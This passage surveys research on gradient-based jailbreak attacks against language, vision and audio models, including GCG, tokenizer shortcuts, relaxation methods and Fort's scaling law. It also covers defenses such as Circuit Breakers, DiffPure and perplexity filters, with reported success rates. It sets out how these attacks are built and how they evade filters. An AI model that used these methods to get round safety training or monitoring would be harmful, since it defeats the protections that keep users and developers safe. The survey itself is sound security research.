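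The text was also worse at jailbreaking overall. On the split of requests suggested above, it succeeded about 46 percent of the time, only slightly more often than an ordinary picture. It more than doubled the success rate for identity attacks but halved it for violence and crime. In the automated toxicity test, it did about as well as the most tightly limited picture (54.8 against 53.6 percent), despite its higher loss. How well an input fits the 66 sentences therefore only imperfectly predicts how well it jailbreaks the model.

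Qi and colleagues cautioned that no theory guarantees that images are easier to attack, and that better discrete search might narrow the gap. Zou and colleagues published a stronger token search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the following month.

The comparison has another weakness, which better search wouldn't fix. Replacing text with a picture makes the input continuous, but it also gives the attacker many more values to set and gives the language model a kind of input that its safety training never covered. Any of these changes could explain why the attack succeeds with a picture. A cleaner test would still use a picture but make the input discrete.

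### A model that reads pictures as codes

Chameleon, Meta's family of models with a learned image tokenizer, comes close to providing that test. The tokenizer's encoder produces vectors of 256 numbers, and the tokenizer replaces each one with the closest entry in its list of codes, a step called quantization. The language model's input is then as discrete as text.

Quantization blocks the gradient. Suppose the encoder's output is a single number and the list contains only the codes 0.2 and 0.8. Outputs of 0.30 and 0.31 both become 0.2, so the slope is zero. It stays zero until the output passes 0.5, where the code jumps to 0.8. An attacker who computes the slope of the loss for each pixel therefore gets zero every time and can't tell whether to raise or lower that pixel's value.

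Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, got around this with what they call a tokenizer shortcut. They trained a small network to imitate the quantization step smoothly, and put it in the tokenizer's place so that gradients could flow back to the pixels. They built two versions:

- The embedding shortcut turns each of the encoder's vectors directly into an embedding for the language model. The result should be close to the embedding of the correct code, but it can be any vector.
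- The 1-hot shortcut gives each code a probability and passes on the average of the code embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. When one code gets nearly all the probability, the result is almost the same as real quantization.

Using a shortcut, Rando and colleagues optimized pictures to make the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon begin its answer with an affirmative sentence that mentioned the request. They set no perturbation budget. For comparison, they used GCG to optimize 20 text tokens. They tested both attacks on 80 harmful requests, of which Chameleon answered 2.5 percent without an attack.

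| Attack | One input per request, with shortcut | One input per request, real tokenizer | One input for all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, embedding shortcut | 70.0% | 0.0% | 72.5% |
| Picture, 1-hot shortcut | 71.3% | 47.5% | 53.8% |
| Text (GCG) | no shortcut needed | 63.8% | 50.0% |

For the last column, Rando and colleagues optimized a single picture or text on ten other requests and then tested it on all 80. Their main result was a picture that succeeded on 72.5 percent of requests not used in its training.

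The pictures also took less computation to make. Rando and colleagues counted one unit of computation for each of the attacker's tokens in a forward pass through the network and three for each in a backward pass. A successful attack took about 100 steps with either method. A picture needs one forward and one backward pass over 1,024 tokens per step, or about 400,000 units in total. GCG handles only 20 tokens but has to try 512 candidate texts per step, so it needs about 1.06 million units, 2.7 times as many. The gap is much smaller than the factor of 12 in Qi and colleagues' comparison, and Rando and colleagues hadn't tried to make either method efficient.

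The middle column of the table matters most for the continuity question. The success rates in the first column come from a modified model in which the shortcut still replaced the tokenizer, so the language model again received continuous input. When Rando and colleagues put the real tokenizer back, every picture made with the embedding shortcut failed. The 72.5 percent figure also comes from the embedding shortcut, so it almost certainly describes the modified model too. Pictures made with the 1-hot shortcut still worked on 47.5 percent of requests, but text attacks succeeded more often.

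These results partly support Qi and colleagues. With continuous input, pictures did at least as well as text. The difference was only six out of 80 for individual requests, which could easily be chance, but it was larger for a single universal input. Pictures did worse than text when the input was discrete, even though a picture supplied about 50 times as many tokens. Much of the pictures' advantage therefore seems to depend on continuity.

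But discrete input didn't make Chameleon safe. A success rate of 47.5 percent is far above 2.5 percent, and GCG reached 63.8 percent without any continuous input. Continuous input makes a working attack easier to find, but it can't be the underlying reason Chameleon's safety training fails, because the training fails against optimized inputs of both kinds.

Even the 47.5 percent probably underestimates how well pictures can work through the real tokenizer, because Rando and colleagues optimized them for a substitute. Success with the real tokenizer also varied from 0 to 47.5 percent across the settings they tried, depending on how sharply the 1-hot shortcut chose between codes. The gradient for the other codes vanished if the choice was too sharp, and the model received blends of codes that the real tokenizer never produces if it was not sharp enough. In two of the intermediate settings,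 the pictures worked about equally often with and without the shortcut, but less often than at the best setting.

A straight-through estimator avoids the mismatch. The attacker uses the real codes in the forward pass and treats quantization as the identity function in the backward pass. The gradient is only approximate, but the attacker tests every image on the unmodified model during optimization. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) describes attacks of this kind on image classification with discrete codes. Using the same method to attack Chameleon's refusals would test the continuity view better than the available attack does.

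Rando and colleagues also found that none of the universal pictures worked on the 30-billion-weight Chameleon. On a version of LLaVA, the pictures raised success only from 8.8 to 10 percent, while the best GCG text reached 41.3 percent. Someone who has the weights can do better than either attack by altering the model's internal activations. The researchers found a direction in Chameleon's activations associated with refusing, subtracted it while the model ran, and got harmful answers to 81.3 percent of requests.

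### Whether continuous inputs are harder to defend

Qi and colleagues also argued that continuous inputs are hard to defend. They thought adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked inputs, would take too much compute for large language models. Many methods for protecting image classifiers also rely on a fixed list of possible labels, which a language model doesn't have. These methods are usually designed for attacks that change the image only slightly, but a user who wants forbidden output can change it as much as they like.

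Qi and colleagues found one defense that helped. DiffPure adds random noise to an incoming picture and then uses an image-generating model to reconstruct a clean version, which tends to remove the optimized pattern. It reduced MiniGPT-4's toxicity rate with the unlimited picture from 66.0 percent to between 31.0 and 33.8 percent, slightly below the 34.8 percent for an ordinary picture. It worked less well on the picture with a budget of 16/255, reducing the rate from 53.6 percent to between 37.5 and 49.8 percent, depending on the amount of noise. They warned that an attacker who knows about the defense might optimize a picture to survive it, and noted that it does nothing when attackers run the model themselves.

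Rando and colleagues tested a different defense, Circuit Breakers, in which the developer retrains the model to disrupt the internal states that lead to harmful output, whatever input produced them. They trained this defense on text only, then optimized new images and texts against the protected model.

| Attack, one input per request | Normal Chameleon | With Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Picture, embedding shortcut | 70.0% | 3.8% |
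| Picture, 1-hot shortcut | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| Text (GCG) | 63.8% | 10.0% |

The defense worked at least as well on images as on the text attacks it was designed for. Rando and colleagues tested it with the shortcuts in place, so the attacker could adjust continuous input, and the attacks still almost always failed. This counts against the idea that every new kind of input needs its own defense. If a defense acts on what happens inside the model, how the harmful request got there may not matter much.

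Chameleon with Circuit Breakers often produced gibberish, which the automatic judges sometimes misclassified as harmful, so Rando and colleagues excluded answers with many special characters. A model that breaks down this way is safe partly because it is no longer useful. The attacks also used the same objective as before, and one designed to get around Circuit Breakers might work better.

Continuous inputs do give attackers an advantage over text in evading filters. Developers can measure perplexity, which is how unexpected a model finds each token in its input, and reject prompts that score too high. The texts that GCG found had higher perplexity than ordinary prompts. The adversarial pictures had slightly lower perplexity than ordinary pictures, so the same filter would have let them through.

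### The same attack with sound

Qi and colleagues expected their attack to work with other continuous inputs, and Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) tested it with audio in *I am bad*. They used the same 66 sentences to optimize recordings for SALMONN, a 7-billion-weight audio model that, like MiniGPT-4, is built on Vicuna. They evaluated the recordings on harmful requests that SALMONN refused without an attack.

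The best recording succeeded on 65 percent of requests for hateful text about the groups in the 66 sentences. As with pictures, the effect extended to other kinds of harmful request. Gupta and colleagues reached 55 percent in the best case with inaudible changes, but most recordings did much worse, and the average across all their experiments with a cap on the change to each sound sample was 17.7 percent. Even unoptimized random noise succeeded 8 percent of the time, so this model's refusals were fragile to begin with.

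SALMONN processes sound partly through Whisper, a speech recognition network, so Gupta and colleagues could check what words Whisper detected in the optimized recordings. It transcribed one piece of music as a speaker describing himself as a bigot, although a human listener would hear only music with added noise. Gradient descent had apparently hidden a kind of spoken prompt in the recording. This resembles the words that appeared in Bailey and colleagues' adversarial patches, and suggests that a continuous attack can work partly by putting language into the image or audio. Attacks can also succeed without changing the detected words, since the inaudible versions kept their original transcripts and still worked between 7 and 40 percent of the time.

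The success rate also depended on the starting point. When Gupta and colleagues began with silence, it never passed 10 percent, even after a long optimization, but it went above 30 percent when they began with random noise. The attacker could change every sample freely in both cases, so continuous input doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find a good attack.

The attack still works on newer audio models. In *Sparse Tokens Suffice*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen3-Omni, a 2025 model that accepts text, images and sound. They optimized a separate recording for each request, rewarding an affirmative opening in the model's usual style. They also penalized responses that stopped right after the opening, a failure that had lowered the success rate of some earlier attacks. By the lower of their two measures, 87 percent of the attacks succeeded.

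Fang and colleagues then looked at where in the recording the gradient was large. The encoder divided a typical recording into about 60 segments, and ten accounted for about 92 percent of the total squared gradient. When they updated only the quarter of the segments with the largest gradients at each step, the success rate barely changed, at 86 percent. Optimizing the whole recording first and removing most of the changes afterward didn't work. An attacker can therefore use the gradient to decide both how to change the sound and which parts to change.

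### Newer vision-language models

In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several image attacks on Qwen2-VL-7B, a model from 2024. They mainly wanted images that transfer to other models, but they also measured success on the model used for optimization. Without an attack, the model complied with 18.4 percent of the 315 harmful requests in the test set.

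Their own method reached 81.6 percent with a single picture. It rewards answers that are close in meaning to a chosen target, whereas earlier attacks rewarded an exact sequence of tokens. The attack also adds instructions to the user's text, but those instructions alone reached only 15.9 percent, so the picture accounted for most of the effect. An older method that optimizes a picture and text together reached 97.8 percent.

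Cui and colleagues also repeated Qi and colleagues' original attack, using a picture optimized on derogatory sentences. It succeeded on three of 315 requests (0.95 percent), far below the rate with no attack, possibly because the picture pushed the model toward hateful text unrelated to the request, while the judge counted only answers that did what the user had asked. The most surprising part of the 2023 result, that a few hateful sentences were enough to make a model give all kinds of harmful answers, didn't happen with this model.

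The choice of loss can matter just as much on other models. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) optimized one picture per model to make the model begin its response to any request affirmatively. On Phi-3.5-Vision, a small Microsoft model from 2024, a picture optimized for one fixed opening succeeded on 20.5 percent of harmful requests. When they varied the opening during optimization, success rose to 93.4 percent. The same change raised success from 48.3 to 65.0 percent on Llama 3.2 Vision and from 48.3 to 72.9 percent on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL.

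A text suffix did worse on all three, with success rates between 24 and 40 percent. That comparison favors the pictures, because Rahmatullaev and colleagues optimized each picture on the model they were attacking but used a ready-made suffix from other models. A fair comparison would need a text search with the same access to the weights.

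## The view that text is as vulnerable but harder to search

Qi and colleagues concluded from their jailbreak images that vision adds a weakness to a language model. Carlini and colleagues suspected that the language model already had the weakness, but that existing search methods were not good enough to find it through text.

Carlini and colleagues start from the image attacks, which show that some input vectors make an aligned model produce harmful output. Text attacks mostly failed, but they also failed on test problems with a known solution, so their failure on aligned models isn't evidence that those models are safe. A better search method might therefore find text that makes the models produce harmful output, as gradient descent already finds such images. Carlini and colleagues called this a conjecture because they couldn't prove it. A harmful image generally produces vectors that don't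 match any text, so its success doesn't guarantee that some text would have the same effect.

### Thirty tokens against one picture

Carlini and colleagues used both text and image attacks to try to make a model produce a chosen toxic phrase in the middle of a harmless conversation. The text attacker could change up to 30 tokens, a limit set to match the image experiments, where MiniGPT-4 turns a picture into 32 vectors. The attacker controlled only the user's message, so the marker that opens the model's turn always came between the attack and the answer. Earlier researchers had often let the attacker control everything up to the first word of the output, which makes the attack easier.

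Of the two search methods tested, ARCA and GBDA, ARCA did better. When the attacker's tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84 percent of the time on GPT-2, which had no chat or safety training, and 61 percent on a chat version of LLaMA without safety training. On Vicuna, whose developers had trained it to avoid toxic output, ARCA succeeded 8 percent of the time and GBDA 1 percent.

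The image attack used the same collection of toxic phrases and the same source of conversations. It succeeded every time on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. The random starting pictures didn't have to change much. LLaVA needed about a fifth to a third as much change as the others, so details of a model's design affect how easy the attack is.

Carlini and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the chosen phrase appeared anywhere in the output. This is a lenient standard. In one text experiment, for example, Vicuna swore at the user and then explained that it was kidding. The goal is also unusual, since jailbreaks usually seek an answer to a harmful request rather than particular words.

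### A test with known answers

ARCA's 8 percent success rate against Vicuna could mean that Vicuna's safety training works or that ARCA is a poor search method. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues tested the search methods on problems the researchers had already solved by brute force. Because these problems were known to have solutions, any failure would be due to the search method.

Picking a target word first and then looking for a text that produces it could take forever. They worked backward instead, using GPT-2 because it was cheap enough to run so many times:

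1. They took a piece of text from Wikipedia, such as the word "Barack".
2. They put many different token sequences in front of it and recorded which token GPT-2 predicted next. They tried every sequence of a given length, or a million random ones if there were too many.
3. They kept the pieces of text for which the prediction was almost always the same, with rare exceptions. After "Barack", GPT-2 nearly always predicts "Obama". But if the text before it is "The first name [", the model is likely to close the bracket instead.
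4. They made the rarest prediction the target.

The search method then received the text and the target, and had to find tokens to put in front of the text. The targets had a probability of one in a million, and the attacker could set 2 to 20 tokens. Carlini and colleagues also gave the methods extra tokens, which should make the task much easier because many more sequences could work.

| Tokens the attacker could set | Solved by ARCA | Solved by GBDA |
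|---|---|---|
| As in the test | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Even with ten times as many tokens, the better method failed on more than two thirds of the problems that brute force had solved. The failure of these methods on Vicuna was therefore not evidence that it was robust.

The test doesn't show that harmful texts exist for Vicuna, though, because the targets were harmless words and GPT-2 had no safety training to overcome. For that part of the conjecture, Carlini and colleagues relied on the image results and the guess that text could push a model into similar states.

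### Why the gradient misleads a search over tokens

Gradient descent works on images because the attacker can change them in small steps. The gradient is nearly accurate for a small change, and the attacker recomputes it before the next one. Replacing a token jumps from one embedding to another, and the gradient at the old embedding may be useless at that distance.

In the earlier example of two-number embeddings, "cat" is at (0.2, 0.7) and "dog" is at (0.3, 0.6). We now add "tax" at (0.9, 0.5) and define the loss for an embedding (*a*, *b*) as (*a* − 0.4)² + (*b* − 0.6)². The attacker's text currently contains "cat", where the loss is 0.05 and the slopes are −0.4 for *a* and 0.2 for *b*. To predict how a swap would change the loss, the attacker multiplies each slope by the change in that number and adds the results. For "dog", the predicted change is (−0.4)(0.1) + (0.2)(−0.1) = −0.06.

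| Swap | Change predicted by the gradient | Actual change | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" to "dog" | −0.06 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| "cat" to "tax" | −0.32 | +0.21 | 0.26 |

The gradient ranks "tax" far ahead of "dog", but swapping in "tax" multiplies the loss by five, while "dog" removes most of it. Moving toward "tax" lowers the loss at first, but the full swap goes well past the lowest point. With a picture, the attacker could have taken a short step in the best direction, to (0.24, 0.68), and lowered the loss to 0.032, very close to what the slopes predict.

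In a real attack, each embedding has thousands of numbers, the attacker chooses from tens of thousands of tokens, and the loss is much less regular. Swaps at different positions also interact. Two swaps may each raise the loss on their own but lower it together, so a method that changes one token at a time can get stuck where no single swap helps.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

Within a month, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) bore out the conjecture. It introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the token search that later studies of image attacks often use for comparison. Carlini and his colleague Milad Nasr co-wrote the paper.

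GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps. The attacker adds a meaningless suffix to a harmful request and computes the gradient in one backward pass, which gives a predicted effect for every possible swap at every position in the suffix. The attacker then draws a random sample from the most promising swaps, runs the model on each resulting text to measure the actual loss, keeps the best one, and repeats the process. In the example above, GCG would have tried both "dog" and "tax" and chosen "dog".

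None of this was very new, since AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, also checks a shortlist. But AutoPrompt picks one position in advance at each step and tries replacements only there. Zou and colleagues gave AutoPrompt and their own method the same number of trials. They also tested GBDA and PEZ, which both search through continuous values and convert the result to tokens.

| Method | Exact harmful text, Vicuna | Exact harmful text, Llama 2 | Harmful request, Vicuna | Harmful request, Llama 2 |
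|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 95% | 45% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 99% | 56% |

An attack counted as successful in the first two columns only if the model wrote a particular harmful text word for word, while in the last two the model only had to make a reasonable attempt to comply with a request. Zou and colleagues also optimized single suffixes on 25 requests at once, and these worked on 98 percent of new requests for Vicuna and 84 percent for Llama 2.

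AutoPrompt's 95 percent success rate on Vicuna suggests that weak search was not the only reason earlier text attacks failed. AutoPrompt was three years old, and ARCA, which Carlini and colleagues considered stronger, had reached only 8 percent on the same family of models. Much of the difference probably comes from the attacks' goals. Carlini and colleagues wanted a specific toxic phrase, whereas Zou and colleagues optimized for an affirmative opening that restated the request and let the model write the rest. With that goal, Vicuna was already easy to attack through text using the tools of the time.

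Zou and colleagues thought the target opening of the model's reply had to restate the request, because a text attack aimed only at "Sure" might find a suffix that diverts the model from the request to something harmless. They expected this to matter less for images. But when Rando and colleagues aimed only at "Sure" in their image attack on Chameleon, success fell from 70 to 18.8 percent, so image attacks also need a well-chosen target.

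Some of the suffixes were partly readable. One contained what looks like an instruction to repeat the first sentence and put "Sure" next to it, which is close to what the loss rewarded. Optimized images and recordings also sometimes contain words from the attacker's goal, so both kinds of search can produce something like an ordinary instruction.

### Searching smoothly and rounding to tokens

Another way to attack text is to treat it as continuous during the search. In this method, called relaxation, each position holds a blend of tokens, and the attacker adjusts the proportions by gradient descent before converting the result to real tokens.

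Converting a blend back into a single word can undo the progress. A blend of 60 percent "cat" and 40 percent "dog" has the embedding (0.24, 0.66) and a loss of 0.029, below the 0.05 for "cat". Rounding to the larger share gives "cat" again, so the loss returns to 0.05. Rando and colleagues had the same problem with Chameleon's image codes.

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) made relaxation competitive by keeping the blends close to real tokens. After each gradient step, the method projects the proportions so that none is negative and their sum is 1, which sets many to exactly zero. A second projection pushes each position further toward a single token. The method then rounds to real tokens, measures the loss of the resulting text and keeps the best text so far. On one Falcon model, it narrowed the choice from about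 65,000 tokens per position to about 10.

With 60 seconds of computing time per request, the method succeeded on 87 percent of requests to Vicuna, compared with 83 percent for GCG and 40 percent for GBDA. The time is averaged over 25 attacks that Geisler and colleagues ran in parallel. They also tuned their method on Vicuna. Discrete prompts were still much harder to find than blends, and the search sometimes ran for many steps without producing a better text.

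Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, optimized free embedding vectors instead of blends. Free vectors tend to drift far from any token, so they added a penalty to the loss:

λ‖*e* − *ē*‖²

Here *e* is a vector being optimized, *ē* is the average of all token embeddings, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Most token embeddings lie near the average, so the penalty keeps the vector from straying too far from the nearest token. At the end, the attacker replaces each vector with its nearest token. In their own tests on Llama 2, the attack succeeded on 31.5 percent of requests, compared with 10 percent for GCG and 7 percent for the method of Geisler and colleagues.

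### Thirty-three text attacks with the same budget

The results of such comparisons depend heavily on which attacks are tuned and by whom. *Claudini* (2026) tested 33 published text attacks, giving each the same amount of computation. Each attack had to find 15 tokens that would make a model write ten randomly chosen tokens. Because the targets are random, tricks designed for jailbreaks don't help, and the test measures only how well each attack searches. The table shows some of the results, including those for a new method that an AI agent designed.

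| Method | How it searches | Average loss, five models | Loss on Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best published method, untuned | Token swaps | 3.23 | 3.41 |
| GCG | Token swaps | 4.43 | 4.15 |
| Geisler and colleagues | Blends, then rounding | 4.44 | 3.54 |
| Jacob Chacko and colleagues | Free vectors, then rounding | 16.48 | 13.53 |
| Designed by an AI agent | Relaxation, then rounding | 1.85 | 4.49 |

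The method of Jacob Chacko and colleagues, which had beaten GCG three to one in its developers' tests, came second to last among the untuned methods. This task differs from jailbreaking, so a method can do badly on it and still be good at jailbreaks. But the near tie between GCG and the method of Geisler and colleagues suggests that smooth search has no general advantage when the result has to be text.

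The AI-designed method came from an agent running Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers gave it the 33 methods and their scores, and it wrote and tested new versions in a loop. Most of the gains came from combining existing methods and adjusting their settings. Its best method for this task started from a relaxation, but the best methods swapped tokens in another experiment on an OpenAI model that filters harmful requests.

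The task is also a modern version of the known-solution test, because 15 tokens are enough to include the ten target tokens and get the model to repeat them. Another agent, running GPT-5.5, found this shortcut within eight attempts and started its search from the target. This lowered the loss on Qwen2.5-7B to 0.04, compared with 0.24 for the best method without the shortcut. The researchers left the shortcut out of their main comparison because it doesn't measure how well a method searches.

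On Llama 2, all of these searches missed a simple solution by a wide margin. The losses appear to be averages per target token, because guessing uniformly among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.4. If so, GCG's loss of 4.15 means the model gave each target token a probability of about 1.6 percent. Carlini and colleagues' warning therefore still applies. An effective text may exist even when a good text search from 2026 fails to find one.

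### Success rates on newer models

The highest success rates on harmful requests in this group of studies come from a search that doesn't use gradients. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) builds a readable text step by step. At each step, the search keeps only continuations to which a language model assigns fairly high probability and tests whether the resulting text makes the target model comply. It counts a harmful answer in any wording as a success, so it doesn't depend on the answer having a fixed opening.

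The attack succeeded on an average of 99.71 percent of requests across 26 open-weight models, and on every request for 24 of them. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier version that averaged 89.41 percent on 18 models. That version worked less well on models, such as Llama 2, that strongly favor a few possible continuations. The new version uses Vicuna to write the text, which then also works on those models.

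The average makes open models look somewhat weaker than they are. Many of the 26 models date from 2023, and one, Zephyr, had no safety training. The newest are the DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 models from 2025, so the result doesn't cover open models as recent as Kimi K3. The search also stops at the first success and can try thousands of texts per request. As with Schwinn and colleagues' embedding attacks, this gives an automatic judge many chances to wrongly count a failed attempt as a success.

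Even so, the result goes beyond the conjecture of Carlini and colleagues, who expected that a strong enough optimizer might find rare texts that break an aligned model. Lian and colleagues found effective texts among fairly natural sentences, and needed 15 seconds on one GPU to succeed on 96 percent of requests to the Vicuna model with 7 billion weights. Effective texts must be common for that kind of search to find them so quickly.

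Training against attacks hasn't eliminated the vulnerability either. Meta trained Meta-SecAlign-70B to ignore instructions planted in untrusted text. In the *Claudini* experiments, the attacker had to make the model write one fixed word instead of doing what the user asked. The best published method, after tuning, succeeded in 82 percent of 50 tests. The best methods designed by AI agents succeeded in all 50, although the agents had developed them on other models with random targets.

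### Compliance and exact control

Carlini and colleagues formally conjectured that better text attacks could make an aligned model produce harmful output, and GCG confirmed this. In their abstract they made the stronger suggestion that text might give an attacker the same level of control as images, but the evidence for that is weaker.

Making a model write a particular text takes much more control than getting it to comply, since a model that complies writes the answer itself. GCG almost always got Vicuna to comply, but it made Vicuna write an exact text only 88 percent of the time, and Llama 2 only 57 percent. Bailey and colleagues' picture, by contrast, made a vision-language model built on Llama 2 write one exact sentence nearly every time, whatever the user asked. Text searches mostly failed to make models write the random targets in *Claudini*, which are an even harder test of control,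 but nobody tried pictures on the same targets.

Images may therefore still have an advantage over text when an attacker needs specific output, but text is often enough for a user who just wants a forbidden answer.

### Cost, readability and filters

A month after GCG appeared, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, gave reasons to think that text would remain safer in practice. They estimated that a GCG attack required five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision. Their own attack needed 513,000 model evaluations, whereas a single gradient computation can be enough to fool an image classifier.

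That comparison exaggerates the advantage of image attacks over text attacks when the target is a language model, which is harder to attack than a classifier. Carlini and colleagues allowed up to 500 gradient steps per image, and Rando and colleagues estimated that GCG needed only 2.7 times as much computation as their image attack. Text attacks have also become faster since 2023, taking a minute or less per request on the older models that Geisler and colleagues and Lian and colleagues tested.

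Jain and colleagues' second argument was that GCG's texts are gibberish, which makes them easy to filter. They rejected any prompt whose perplexity was higher than that of every plain harmful request in their test set. This caught practically all of GCG's prompts on five models. An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the loss, but then the goal of passing the filter competes with the goal of getting a harmful answer. When perplexity was weighted heavily enough for a fifth of the attacks to pass a stricter filter, which checked the prompt in short stretches, the attack worked about as well as no attack. Jain and colleagues would have expected gradient descent to meet both goals easily with a picture.

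The stricter filter also rejected about one in ten ordinary prompts, too many for a public service. When Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt first, GCG's success on Vicuna fell from 79 to 5 percent, the same as without an attack, but the quality of ordinary answers fell by 10 to 15 percent. Paraphrasing also isn't secure against an attacker who has the paraphrasing model's weights, because Jain and colleagues found a prompt that made such a model reproduce an adversarial text exactly.

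They warned that better text search could undo all this, and it has largely done so for perplexity filters. The texts that Lian and colleagues found for the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna had an average perplexity of 24, slightly lower than the 27 for plain harmful requests. A filter set at five times the average for plain requests cut GCG's success on this model from 44 to 2 percent but didn't affect the new attack. A much stricter filter, set at the average, nearly stopped the new attack on the larger Vicuna, but it would also reject many ordinary prompts.

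Even readable adversarial text is harder to hide than a change to an image. Zou and colleagues point out that a person can nearly always see that a token has changed, while a slightly altered picture can look identical to the original. Jain and colleagues note that people rarely check what goes into a language model, so the difference matters mainly to an attacker who plants material on a web page that its owner or visitors might read.

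Existing comparisons also don't establish how much easier pictures are to search than text, because they vary more than the type of input. Carlini and colleagues and Qi and colleagues gave text about as many positions as a picture takes up in MiniGPT-4, but they used search methods that GCG soon outperformed. Rando and colleagues used GCG, but their picture filled 1,024 positions and the text only 20. *Claudini* equalizes computation and length, but only among text attacks. A fair test would give a picture and a text the same number of positions and the same amount of computation, use one of the 2026 search methods for the text, and measure both compliance and exact output.

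## The view that the amount of controllable input decides

An image is continuous and also gives the attacker far more values to choose than a short text does. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, proposed that the amount of input explains much of the weakness. On this view, a model is vulnerable when the attacker controls a lot of input relative to the output they want to control.

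The idea comes from image classifiers. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, but a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection chooses among only 1,000 labels. If all pictures with the same label form one region in the space of possible pictures, Fort expects each region to border nearly all the others, because there are so many directions to move in and so few labels. A short step from any picture could then reach any label. If there are far more possible outputs than input dimensions, most regions can't be neighbors, and a nearby adversarial example may not exist.

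Classifiers have too few labels to test the second case. A language model with a vocabulary of *V* tokens can write *Vᵗ* different texts of *t* tokens, so an experimenter can make the number of possible outputs as large as they like by increasing *t*.

### The scaling law

Fort measured how many output tokens an attacker can dictate exactly:

1. Draw a random context and a random target text of *t* tokens.
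2. Let the attacker add any numbers to the embeddings of the first *a* context tokens, with no limit on their size.
3. Adjust these numbers by gradient descent, usually for 300 steps, to make the target more likely.
4. Count a success if the model writes the target exactly when it always picks its most likely next token.

Short targets nearly always worked and long ones failed. Fort recorded the length at which the success rate fell to 50 percent, and found that it followed a simple law:

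*t*_max = κ · *f* · *a* / *n*

- *t*_max is the longest target the attacker can force half the time.
- *a* is the number of input positions whose embeddings the attacker controls.
- *f* is the fraction of the numbers in each embedding that the attacker may change.
- *n* is the number of different contexts, each with its own target, that the same perturbation has to handle.
- κ is the attack multiplier, the number of output tokens that one fully controlled embedding can fix. It has to be measured for each model.

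With κ = 24.2, an attacker who controls half the numbers in four embeddings can dictate about 48 tokens. If the same perturbation must work in two contexts, the limit is about 24 tokens in each.

Fort tested the law most thoroughly on the 1.4-billion-weight version of Pythia, a family of open research models. Twelve combinations of *a*, *f* and *n* fell close to the same line, with κ at about 128. Because the input was always continuous, these experiments isolate the effect of its amount, which the comparisons between pictures and text could not do.

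An image usually comes before the user's question, so it also matters whether an attacker's control over the output fades with distance. In the smallest Pythia model, placing 100 random tokens between the attacked embedding and the target made no visible difference. With 2,000 tokens in between, one embedding could still determine about eight output tokens.

### Counting in bits

A larger model has longer embeddings, so its attacker controls more numbers per position. To allow for this, Fort measured both input and output in bits. If an embedding has *d* numbers stored with *p* bits each, it contains *dp* bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of *V* takes log₂ *V* bits. The attack resistance χ is the number of input bits the attacker needs for each output bit:

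χ = *dp* / (κ log₂ *V*)

The smallest Pythia model has 70 million weights, embeddings of 512 numbers, 16 bits per number and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens.

- One embedding contains 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits.
- One output token takes log₂ 50,304 ≈ 15.6 bits.
- With κ = 24.2, one embedding fixes 24.2 × 15.6 ≈ 378 bits of output.
- The attack resistance is therefore 8,192 / 378 ≈ 21.7.

An embedding of this size can take 2⁸¹⁹² values; the paper mistakenly gives 2²⁰⁴⁸. If each input bit determined one output bit, a single embedding could determine about 525 tokens instead of 24.

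The bit count depends partly on how the computer stores the numbers. Using 32 bits per number instead of 16 would double χ even if the attack worked exactly as before. Fort also suspected that the model doesn't use all 16 bits. The ratio *d*/κ avoids this problem by counting embedding numbers instead of bits. For this model, the attacker needs about 21 embedding numbers per output token.

### The same test with token swaps

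Fort then attacked the same model through text. The search went through the positions in turn, trying every token in the vocabulary and keeping the one that made the target most likely. It needed 11.7 input tokens to force one output token half the time, 16.7 to force two and 33.4 to force four, which is about 8.3 input tokens per output token for the two longer targets.

Fort averaged these results to about 0.12 output tokens per input token, but this average gives the most weight to the least precise measurement. The usual method, which gives more weight to more precise measurements, yields 0.093, or about 10.7 input tokens per output token.

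Because input and output are both tokens here, χ is the number of input tokens per output token, which Fort finds to be 8.3 on average. Fort writes in the introduction that the two kinds of attack agree within a factor of 2, but 21.7 and 8.3 differ by a factor of 2.6. The claim holds for single-token targets, where the factor is 1.9. Either way, the agreement is fairly close for such different attacks. One embedding controls about 200 times as much output as one token, compared with the 525 times expected from the bit count alone.

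Text attacks are more efficient per bit of input the attacker controls. Fort thought this made sense because the model learned from tokens and never saw arbitrary vectors in training. Fort also concluded that turning input into tokens is a strong defense because it leaves the attacker little to control. Image inputs bypass this defense, as do retrieval systems that pass documents to the model as vectors.

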